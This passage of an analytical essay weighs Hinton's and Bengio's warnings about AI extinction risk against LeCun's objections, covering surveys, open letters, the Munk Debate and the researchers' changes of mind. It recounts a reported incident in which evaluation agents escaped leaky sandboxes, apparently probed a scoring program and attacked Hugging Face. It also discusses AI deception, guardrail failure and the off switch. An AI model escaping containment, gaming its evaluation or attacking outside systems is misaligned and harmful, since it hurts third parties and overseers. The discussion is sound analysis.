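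About 2,600 people answered some version of the extinction question in 2023, and at least half of them, some 1,300 published AI researchers, saw a substantial risk of 5% or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, those 1,300 would be about 6.5% of the people invited. If 30% of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, the share for the whole group would be about a third.

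The true share is probably well above the lower bound. The statement therefore expressed a concern common among AI researchers in 2023, but there is no good evidence that most of them agreed with it.

### Priorities and policy

A researcher can give catastrophe a 5% chance without thinking that the world should make preventing it a priority. The closest evidence on priorities is that 72% of respondents in December 2024 wanted more or much more research on AI safety. They were divided about whether to slow down. According to Portfolio, 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

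They also worried more about some other harms than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

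The 3% figure is sometimes used against the AI Impacts results, but the two come from different questions. A homeowner can think there is a 5% chance that her house will burn down and still worry more about the mortgage. The 3% figure does undermine the impression a reader might get from the list of signatories that leading researchers as a group had come to see extinction as the central problem with AI.

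### Other Turing Award winners

According to the press release, three Turing Award winners signed the statement. The third was Martin Hellman of Stanford, who helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The centre's website also lists Joseph Sifakis, who won in 2007 for work on automatically checking whether computer systems behave as their designers specified. Both are listed there under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", which is fair, since neither made his name in machine learning and a Turing Award alone doesn't make someone an insider in AI.

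Andrew Barto, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, is an insider. He and Richard Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning, wrote its standard textbook and won the 2024 Turing Award. When ACM announced the award in March 2025, Barto criticised AI companies for releasing products to millions of people without adequate safeguards, a complaint more about engineering practice than extinction. He later co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Hinton, Bengio and others. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel and also signed the extinction statement, was another co-author.

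Sutton, by contrast, expects AI to eventually succeed humans as the most capable form of intelligence, and he has argued that people should prepare for this rather than try to prevent it. His 2015 warning about "superintelligent slaves" fits this view, because he was objecting to the attempt to keep such machines under control. Like Moravec, he accepts much of the forecast that alarms Hinton but doesn't regard the outcome as a disaster. Sutton and Barto shared a Turing Award for the same work but have reached quite different conclusions, much as Hinton and LeCun did.

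Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the award in 2000. In 2024 he joined Bengio, Hinton and others in writing an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI systems and of human extinction. His position shows that the concern was not limited to North America and Europe. But ACM has given the Turing Award to more than 75 people, and nobody has surveyed the living winners, so these names, like the original list, don't show what share of the wider group agrees.

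### Later joint letters

Hinton and Bengio later signed more demanding texts, including an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement but were not among the initial signatories of this one. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might well refuse to sign the 2025 statement, so signing it is better evidence of serious alarm than signing the 2023 one.

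The October 2026 letter on containing AI models that can hack is narrower than the 2023 statement. Constantin reports that the signatories want an international body whose duties would include keeping a record of containment failures. A scientist could sign this letter solely because of the attack on Hugging Face, without believing that AI will ever threaten human survival.

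## LeCun's dissent and where the three disagree

In June 2023 LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, as Taylor reported, and he has never claimed otherwise. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about what would happen then. He has six main arguments, and a good reply to one does not answer the others. He made several of them in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, just before he debated Bengio in Toronto that month.

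### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun had argued since at least 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. In the Hub interview he added that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies, but orangutans don't and have no desire to dominate anyone. He also said that the people who want to lead are generally not the smartest. He expected engineers to build machines that were subservient to people and had no wish for power.

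In his own interview with The Hub, Bengio replied with the argument about instrumental goals. He added that an AI system might need "to please us, to fool us", whatever people had asked it to do. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, answered the point about human leaders by writing that the smartest species is in power, even though the smartest people may not be.

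Orangutans are a worse example for LeCun than he seems to have noticed. Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the debate, told The Hub that people have wiped out rainforest species as a by-product of cutting down trees for money. Orangutans live in rainforests and are critically endangered, even though nobody wants to dominate them.

Hinton and Bengio can therefore grant LeCun's point about domination. To answer them, he has to explain why a system with an ordinary goal won't seek control as a means to it.

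### Language models and what might replace them

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, no matter how large they become. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises two of his reasons. The models spend a fixed amount of computation on each response, however hard the question, and they can't think at length about difficult problems as people do. Companies have since weakened both objections by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He also argues that a system that depends on its training data doesn't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next.

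LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns each part of a video into an abstract summary and learns to predict the next summary. Predicting every pixel of the next moment would waste most of a system's computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves. With enough training, JEPA should produce a world model, which a machine could use to predict the results of its actions.

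Bengio agreed in 2023 that language models lacked something, which he called System 2, the slow and deliberate kind of thinking. But he pointed out that many researchers were trying to add it and might need a few years or a few decades. Hinton, by contrast, thinks language models already understand a good deal of what they process.

This dispute matters more for safety than for timing. LeCun himself thinks other designs could reach human-level AI in 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch. But he told The Hub that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so even if larger versions reached human level. He was calm because he expected better designs to replace them within five years. If language models are not replaced and do reach human level, he has already conceded much of what the other two fear.

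He sounded less severe about them in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, since AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. Bengio argues that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could build something better, and his argument doesn't require the AI to be good at much else.

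### Safety by iteration

LeCun compares asking how to make a superintelligent machine safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody can answer yet because the machine doesn't exist. He expects engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, keep them in a sandbox (an isolated environment that a program should not be able to leave), switch them off when something goes wrong, and make them smarter gradually. If a system can't be made safe, he says, people won't build it. He told The Hub that designers in the 1950s had dropped nuclear-powered cars and rockets for this reason.

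The analogy is a good one as long as three things are true:

- Capability grows gradually, so that the early mistakes are small. Bengio fears that a better algorithm could produce a sudden jump.
- The faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. In his September 2026 essay, Bengio argued that training may remove only the cheating that people can detect. If so, a clean test record could mean that a system is safe or that it hides its faults better.
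- Developers stop when they find a serious fault. A nuclear-powered car had few buyers, while AI companies compete for a huge market. Tegmark told The Hub that experts used to advise against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code, and that companies under commercial pressure had already done both.

LeCun also argues that people could switch an advanced AI off. Mogg reports in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* that LeCun told the BBC such a system would still run in a data centre, and that the idea of it escaping control was "not the way anything works in the world". Hinton replies that a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people out of switching it off. That is speculative, but a simpler difficulty is that someone has to notice that the system needs switching off.

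Jet engines became reliable through oversight as well as engineering. Regulators certify them and can ground a fleet, and investigators study every serious crash. Society survived each of those crashes and could learn from it, so LeCun's analogy works much better for an accident that kills 200 people than for one that nobody can recover from.

### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun's more specific answer to the question about motives is to build what he calls objective-driven AI, which would plan towards a goal that people set, within constraints it could not break.

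In a simplified version, the system has a world model f, which predicts the outcome f(a) of any plan a. A cost C measures how far an outcome falls short of the goal. Each guardrail Gᵢ measures one kind of harm, with zero as the limit. The system then chooses

the plan a with the lowest C(f(a)), among those for which every Gᵢ(f(a)) ≤ 0.

Training makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers. The system above would check every plan before acting, which would be an improvement if the checks work.

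Russell's objection to fixed objectives applies in much the same way to fixed guardrails, because someone has to specify in advance everything that counts as harm. Russell would have the machine remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would indicate that it was making a mistake.

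Planning can also make a guardrail fail nearly every time it matters, even if it rarely misjudges a plan. Suppose a system considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its guardrails catch 99.9% of the harmful ones. Ten get through. If harmful shortcuts achieve the goal more efficiently than honest plans do, the system will choose one of those ten.

LeCun's design might still work, and he has been frank that it is unproven. He told The Hub that it was a "potential solution, which we haven't built", so nobody knew whether it worked. A minute later he said that he had a solution and was therefore not worried, but an unbuilt design doesn't justify that conclusion.

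LeCun's design is similar to the guardrail Bengio wants to build at LawZero, but they differ over what should predict the harm. LeCun would put the guardrails inside an agent that plans, whereas Bengio wants to start with AI that is not an agent, so that the part that judges harm has no goal of its own to protect.

### Good AI against bad AI

When The Hub asked LeCun about people who would use AI to do harm, he said that bad actors have existed as long as technology has. He argued that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded", so they will have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

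Bengio's reply that an attacker may have the advantage shows the flaw in the example. A platform does well if it removes 99% of terrorist propaganda, but a defence against engineered pandemics needs to stop more than 99% of attempts, because at that rate there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. LeCun's argument is convincing for harms that a society can absorb in small numbers, which include most of the harm that people do with AI today.

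It is also hard to reconcile with his support for open models. If anyone can download the best model, defenders won't have a better one, so their advantage has to come from money, computing power and numbers. According to NDTV, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, found that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent tests.

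### Concentrated control

*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. In regulatory capture, dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. If people come to depend on AI for most of what they learn, whoever controls the models will have great influence over what they believe. LeCun therefore wants developers to release models openly.

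On 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since 2019 so that governments would ban open models and leave Amodei in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing to protect its dogma. NDTV noted that the history is more complicated, since Sultan Ahmed III authorised a press using Arabic script in 1727. It also noted that Amodei had written in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei does want more caution with powerful open models, because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

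Bengio shares much of LeCun's fear, and it was one of his reasons for signing the pause letter. He has since proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work on defences against rogue AI. According to Audible's description of a conversation with him, the network should have no single point of failure. But he rejects open release as the answer for the most dangerous systems. The report he led says that open-weight models help research and competition, but also that users can remove their safeguards more easily and that nobody can recall them.

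This argument shows that some ways of preventing extinction could themselves be dangerous. That matters when governments choose precautions, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Bengio argued most of these points at the Munk Debates in Toronto. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

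LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to take seriously. She told The Hub that current systems have no desires, and that society's many layers of institutions would protect it from a sudden shock. The only threat she found plausible was a person using AI to cause harm, and she didn't think AI made that person able to endanger humanity. LeCun expected superhuman AI but thought engineers would keep it under control.

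Part of the disagreement was about what the motion meant. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the event, quotes Tegmark as arguing only that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun as calling it "negligible". LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Taken at face value, Hinton's 10% is ten million times larger. Bengio told LeCun that he had admitted there was a safety problem by proposing solutions to it. LeCun could accept this, since jet engines were also a safety problem and engineers solved it.

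| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first reported | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had replied. Even if no one had changed their mind, the result would have been 64 to 36 if 80% of the sceptics and 70% of the others had replied.

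The votes show a net shift of three points, which doesn't establish Munk Debates' other claim, that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. Many people could have switched in opposite directions, and 92% had said beforehand that they were willing to change their minds. The safest conclusion is that most of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing LeCun argue that it wasn't.

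### What would decide the quarrel

The table gives each laureate's position on five points.

| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| When might AI match or surpass people? | 5 to 20 years in 2023; about ten in 2026 | 5 to 20 years in 2023, possibly longer | Years or decades in 2023; 5 to 10 years in a summary by Digital Watch |
| With which architecture? | Large digital networks, perhaps including language models | Current methods plus deliberate reasoning | World models, not language models |
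| With what motives? | Control, as a useful subgoal | The same, or whatever a malicious person asks for | Those that engineers build in |
| Can people correct errors in time? | Nobody yet knows how to be sure | Perhaps not, after a sudden jump or if systems hide their faults | Yes, because progress is gradual |
| What should governments do? | Regulate AI at least as strictly as medicines | Control access to dangerous systems and fund safe ones | Keep research and models open, and not slow down |

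The timing of advanced AI will not settle their disagreement, because their forecasts overlap. The forecasts do differ slightly in subject, since LeCun's 5 to 10 years is for human-level AI, while Hinton and Bengio were forecasting systems that surpass people. If superhuman AI arrived in 2033, all three could say they had expected something like it.

The question about architecture could do a good deal to support Hinton and Bengio's warnings, but little to refute them. If language models reach human level, LeCun's own 2023 remarks imply that the result will be unsafe. If they stall and his world models succeed, Hinton and Bengio will have been wrong about the engineering, but most of their case will stand, because a system that predicts the results of its actions and plans towards an objective is closer to what Bostrom and Russell described than a chatbot is.

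Researchers can investigate the two remaining questions, motives and correction. They could give capable agents ordinary tasks in which gaining access or avoiding shutdown would help, and see how often the agents try it without being told to. They could also test whether a fix that works on one generation of models still works on the next. Repeated success would support LeCun, but if each generation found new ways around the last generation's fixes, iteration would look much less safe. Policy depends on the answers and on how much people fear concentrated power, which no experiment on AI agents can settle.

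### The attack on Hugging Face

Hinton treated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a warning, while LeCun said that this and similar incidents were "totally preventable". LeCun told Forlini (2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". His comments appeared in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview published on 1 October.

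The published investigations support LeCun about the sandboxes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Better isolation would probably have prevented it.

His other claim, that the agents were doing "what they've been asked to do", is only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which nobody had asked them to do. If he means that the agents were doing what would earn a high score, the claim is accurate, but then it describes the alignment problem and is close to Bengio's explanation of the attack.

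As LeCun would predict, the agents don't seem to have wanted to dominate anyone. They still broke into another company's systems, which illustrates Hinton and Bengio's point that AI can be dangerous without such a wish.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. People could still stop the agents, which supports LeCun on the off switch, but the attack had been over for a week before OpenAI identified them as the probable source.

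The event most weakens LeCun's 2023 prediction that developers would keep immature systems in a sandbox while they learned to make them safe. In 2026 one of the leading developers failed to do so, and LeCun himself says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Knowing that an accident was preventable is reassuring only if people can be relied on to prevent the next one. Anyone who agrees with what he said about OpenAI's sandboxes therefore has a reason to want outsiders to inspect them.

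The attack can't show what a much more capable system would do, or whether a well-built sandbox would contain it. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power. The attack is evidence about how these agents were run, and it would take many more cases to learn how safe the systems themselves are.

### Agendas and interests

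LeCun left Meta after twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist. He now runs AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He has not softened his view of AI risk. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and considered Amodei "deluded". Eleven days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development.

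He also told Forlini that people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has focused heavily on AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and blamed it for "paranoia" inside AI companies. Amodei denies being an adherent, though he and several of Anthropic's founders have attended its events. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of two philanthropies aligned with the movement.

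The charge may explain why some people took up the subject, but it doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio well. Hinton traces his change of mind to his work on analog computers, and in 2023 Bengio distanced himself from longtermism, a view common among effective altruists.

LeCun's critics have made a similar charge against him. In 2023, von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta, which released open models and would have been hurt by restrictions on them. LeCun's position at AMI Labs raises a similar question, because the company stands to gain if customers and investors decide that language models are a dead end. But he may just as well have founded the company because he already believed they were. He was making his argument about evolution years before AMI Labs existed, although he was working for Facebook at the time.

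## What the reversals show about the earlier scepticism

Anyone who asks whether LeCun's job shapes his opinions should ask the same about Hinton and Bengio before 2023. For most of their careers they gave the extinction-risk claim little attention, and they too had reasons to want AI research to be a good thing. There are four plausible explanations for why they changed their minds:

- New evidence appeared, and their earlier view had been reasonable until then.
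- They had never properly examined the arguments.
- Their interests and their attachment to their work had kept the arguments out of view.
- Their earlier view was sound, and shock or fashion produced the later one.

More than one of these explanations can be true. It matters which ones are, because many other researchers shared the earlier view, and that view may still be right if shock or fashion explains the reversals.

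### New evidence about timing

If evidence changed their minds, the change should have come soon after the evidence and affected the beliefs the evidence was about. This is largely what happened. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which the Nobel Prize organisation recorded in December 2024, Hinton said he had "always thought superintelligence was a long way off".

Bengio gave a fuller account in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, and he then saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning in GPT-4. He thought OpenAI had probably changed little in the basic design and had mostly used more computing power and longer training or better data.

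This undermined the argument Bengio and others had made in their papers that deliberate reasoning would need ingredients existing networks lacked. If scale alone could supply some of that reasoning, human-level AI required fewer discoveries than Bengio had supposed. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that he thought might close the rest of the gap, which gave him a reason most people didn't have to expect human-level AI sooner.

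It is harder to say whether the old forecasts were reasonable. Hinton defended his in a June 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that neural networks 20 or 30 years earlier were so much worse than people at vision and language that worrying about them becoming smarter than people seemed silly. That is a good defence of what he thought in 1995 or 2005, but a weaker one of what he thought in 2015, when he said that AI would arrive no sooner than 2070. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the online version of Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, also gives a forecast from around that time by Sutton, another leading researcher. Sutton thought there was a 10% chance that AI would never arrive and a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2030, a possibility Hinton had ruled out.

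Researchers also had signs that such forecasts could fail badly. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said it would take at least 20 years before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Russell was telling colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

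A few famous mistakes support wide uncertainty about when breakthroughs will come, but they don't show that experts usually predict breakthroughs too late. AI researchers had often predicted them too early. In 2015, it was reasonable to forecast "probably not for decades" but overconfident to say "no sooner than 2070." McAllester, who had led the 2009 panel's group on long-term control, told Khatchadourian he would be uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

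### Timing and control

People can doubt the extinction-risk claim because they think superintelligence is far off, or because they think humans could control it. A new model can undermine doubts about timing in a few months, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did for Bengio, but it can't do the same to confidence about control. GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, and its developers could switch it off, so its release showed almost nothing about whether people could switch off something much cleverer than themselves. Experiments on current systems can provide indirect evidence, but only if there is a good argument that stronger systems will behave similarly.

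Hinton changed his mind mainly about timing. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine, and he gave the same reason for doubt in the Nobel interview nine years later. But in May 2023 he told Reuters that the risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Expecting superintelligence sooner can greatly raise someone's estimate of the risk, even if nothing else changes. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence, once built, would have a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. If there is a 2% chance that anyone builds one in the next 20 years, the risk over that period is 0.4%. If there is a 50% chance, which is roughly what Hinton gave in December 2024, the risk is 10%. That is 25 times higher, though the person's opinion about control hasn't changed. Hinton's argument about digital copies complicates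 this a little, because it also suggests that a superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans, which would make it harder to control.

Bengio first shortened his forecast. He then read more about AI safety and changed his mind about that too, concluding that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. ChatGPT prompted him to read, but the argument he found had been in print for years.

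Many of the earlier sceptics had argued that advanced AI was too far off to worry about. Selman told Khatchadourian that the mood at the 2009 panel had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it ridiculous to discuss the subject when AI was "eons away". Etzioni said that many of the disagreements came from differences in the time scale people had in mind. Hinton's reversal counts against this kind of scepticism, but much less against LeCun's, because LeCun expects superhuman AI and thinks engineers will be able to control it.

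Even a correct forecast that superintelligence is far off doesn't settle when to start work on safety. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to protect them. Finding an owl egg seems so difficult that they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have an egg. Bostrom feared that learning to control AI would take longer than building it. If control takes 40 years to work out and a superintelligence takes 30 years to build, people who wait until the danger is close won't finish in time.

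### How well they knew the arguments

If Hinton and Bengio had never examined the arguments, we would expect them to have published few replies before 2023 and to have found old arguments new. Hinton fits this fairly well. In a 2023 interview on WNYC, he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". Joshua Rothman, the New Yorker editor who interviewed him, summed up Hinton's earlier attitude as "Why worry about it?" On the 2025 podcast, Hinton said he had been slow to recognise that AI might become smarter than humans and make them irrelevant, which other people had recognised 20 years earlier.

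Hinton had still thought about the problem enough to give Khatchadourian a clear answer about control in 2015. He seems to have accepted the worrying conclusion but not pursued it. In the Nobel interview he pointed out that Turing had implied much the same in the early 1950s, but that most people "just don't think about that problem until it gets close".

The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit Bengio well. He read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk. He writes that he understood Russell's arguments "intellectually" but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. In the June 2023 FAQ, he also said he had been interested in catastrophic risk for about a decade.

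Bengio had met the argument for AI risk and understood it. His reply at the time was that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably be quite different from existing systems, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for it. That was a reason to postpone safety work, but it didn't show that the eventual system would be safe, and Bengio doesn't claim to have had a separate argument for that.

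He writes that it had "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous or whether researchers should withhold some code from the public. Yet his fear of misuse, which became central to his case in 2023, depends on those questions.

Decades before 2015, Etzioni had similarly explored the philosophical problems in a brief paper and decided they were too remote to think about productively. In each case, a forecast about timing made closer study of control seem pointless. Neglect therefore partly explains the earlier scepticism, though "never examined" is too strong for Bengio.

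The two men judge their earlier selves differently. In November 2026, Bengio told CBS News, "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier", which implies that the evidence or the arguments were already available. Hinton is easier on himself. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he feels no guilty regret, by which he means regret for doing something he knew at the time was wrong. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again", he said, although he wished he had thought about safety earlier. The two views are consistent, because building neural networks may have been right even if failing to think about their consequences was a mistake.

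### Interest and attachment to the work

A researcher's interests could include salary, shares, funding and reputation. Attachment is more personal, because someone who has spent 40 years on a project will want it to have been worthwhile even if nobody pays them to think so.

Bengio attributes his earlier scepticism mainly to his attachment to his work. He described how hard it was to doubt research around which he had built his career and identity, but objected that he had never said he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline claimed. He thinks people in that position tend to brush the doubts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments, and he says he too was "somehow looking the other way". He told CBS News that, like most humans, he had focused on the good side of his work.

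The harms he took up before 2023 fit this account. He helped start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and he supported rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A government could adopt all of these while he kept trying to give neural networks human-level reasoning. Loss of control, however, raised the question of whether he should be doing that research at all. But discrimination and autonomous weapons were also much closer in 2018 than superintelligence was, so he could have chosen the same causes without bias.

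Hinton's record doesn't suggest that money decided what he believed. Metz reported that he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding. Google later paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students, yet his view of language models began to change in 2022, while he still worked there. His job did affect what he said in public before he resigned, which is a reason to be careful with the public statements of researchers who work for AI companies. But he probably took months, not years, to make his change of mind public.

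Curiosity was a stronger motive for Hinton. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project and said that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. According to Metz, Hinton no longer says this. The remark suggests that, despite his love of the work, he knew it might be dangerous and carried on.

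Hinton also told the Nobel interviewer that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say". He learned this partly as a child of atheists at a Christian school, and it helped him keep working on neural networks when nearly everyone in computer science thought they were hopeless. The same habit may have made it easier to ignore people who warned him that neural networks would become too capable.

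Attachment to their life's work can't explain why the reversals came in 2023, because neither man was noticeably less attached to it that spring than he had been five years earlier. Attachment could delay a change of mind, but something else had to overcome it, and the new models are the obvious candidate. The best explanation of Bengio's reversal combines the two. Attachment helped him avoid the question of risk while he expected advanced AI to be far off, but he could no longer avoid it once his forecast shortened.

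Hinton now attributes the behaviour of AI companies to self-interest. In June 2026 he told Fortune that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone interested in the future of humanity might try many ways to develop better AI. Bengio, as a professor, did not have the same incentives, yet he did not ask whether his own research was dangerous until 2023.

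### Shock and fashion

Bengio and Hinton were certainly shocked. TIME described Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared his situation to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb. In the August 2023 essay, he wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton told the Guardian that he had "suddenly become aware" of the danger of something really bad happening.

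Strong feelings don't show that a belief is mistaken. A person who discovers that a confident forecast was wrong by decades ought to be surprised, and a person who thinks his grandchild may be in danger will be upset whether or not he has reasoned well. Looking at how the belief formed and whether it lasted helps to tell a sound change of mind from an overreaction.

Bengio first defended his old view by looking for evidence that ChatGPT was still far from human reasoning. His concern then grew over several months, which is too slow for a panic. He doesn't seem to have been following a fashion either, since he started to change his mind in the winter, before the open letters and the wave of press coverage. Hinton was one of the first researchers of his standing to sound the alarm, so he can't have been following a fashion, though he may have started one. Opinion in the field also didn't shift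 much. The median estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts surveys was the same in late 2023 as in 2022.

The alarm hasn't faded as people have got used to chatbots, which it should have if novelty had caused it. Hinton was still warning about superintelligence in 2026, and Bengio had become more worried since the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton's estimate of the risk did fall, from 50% in May 2023 to 10 to 20% later, and that is the nearest thing to a correction. But he had based the 50% on how little anyone knew, and he said on the 2025 podcast that the later figure was "just gut".

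However, their persistence is weaker evidence than it seems. Hinton now describes warning people as his main mission, and Bengio runs an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real. Either would be embarrassed to change his mind again, so they may now be reluctant to question the new belief because they are attached to it, as they were to the old one. Bengio accepts that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

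Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think researchers fear the wrong things. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes the journalist Alex Reisner's account of hearing Bengio talk about AI systems that deceive their creators and politicians who use AI to influence the public. Reisner complained that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate or seriously discussed chatbots' effects on mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a related point in a speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" If they are right, extinction gets some of its attention because it is fashionable, but it could still be a real danger.

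### How far to trust their own accounts

Most of this evidence comes from Hinton and Bengio, and people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Hinton made a similar point on the radio about how a writer chooses the next word. He said the writer can make up a story afterwards, which has "probably got some element of truth but definitely not the whole story".

Earlier interviews support parts of their accounts. Hinton's claim that he used to think superintelligence was far off matches what he told Khatchadourian in 2015, before he had a reversal to explain. Bengio's description of his earlier attitude matches his 2016 interview, in which he treated the idea of AI taking over as remote from how researchers built AI.

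The details are less reliable. In June 2023 Bengio wrote that he had previously expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, and in August that he had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries". His new forecast was 5 to 20 years both times, with 95% confidence in June and 90% in August. Hinton's old forecast was 30 to 50 years or longer in one interview and perhaps 100 years in Rothman's recollection of another. In every version the expected date was distant, which is what matters here.

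The cause of the change is the least certain part. Hinton has mentioned his work on analog computers, the larger models of 2022 and a language model that explained jokes. He may not know which of these was decisive. His emphasis on analog computers could be accurate, or it could be the explanation a scientist finds most satisfying.

Admissions of fault usually deserve more trust than excuses, because people prefer to look good. By that standard, Bengio's statement that he looked the other way is more credible than Hinton's that he would do the same again. But a convert can also gain from confessing, because a warning is more persuasive from someone who can say he once shared the listener's doubts. Bengio has used his own past this way when answering sceptics.

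### What an old dismissal was worth

Before 2023, a layperson could reasonably have asked why they should worry about AI if the leading researchers didn't. The more likely a researcher was to dismiss the risk even if it was real, the less that dismissal should have reassured the layperson.

Suppose a reader in 2015 gives the extinction-risk claim a 10% chance of being true, and then learns that a famous researcher dismisses it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability as

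P(true | dismissal) = P(true) × P(dismissal | true) / [P(true) × P(dismissal | true) + P(false) × P(dismissal | false)].

A researcher who hasn't examined the argument will probably dismiss it whether or not its claim is true. Say the chance of dismissal is 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. A researcher who has examined the argument carefully should be much better at telling the difference, so say those chances are 0.3 and 0.9.

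| Kind of dismissal | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
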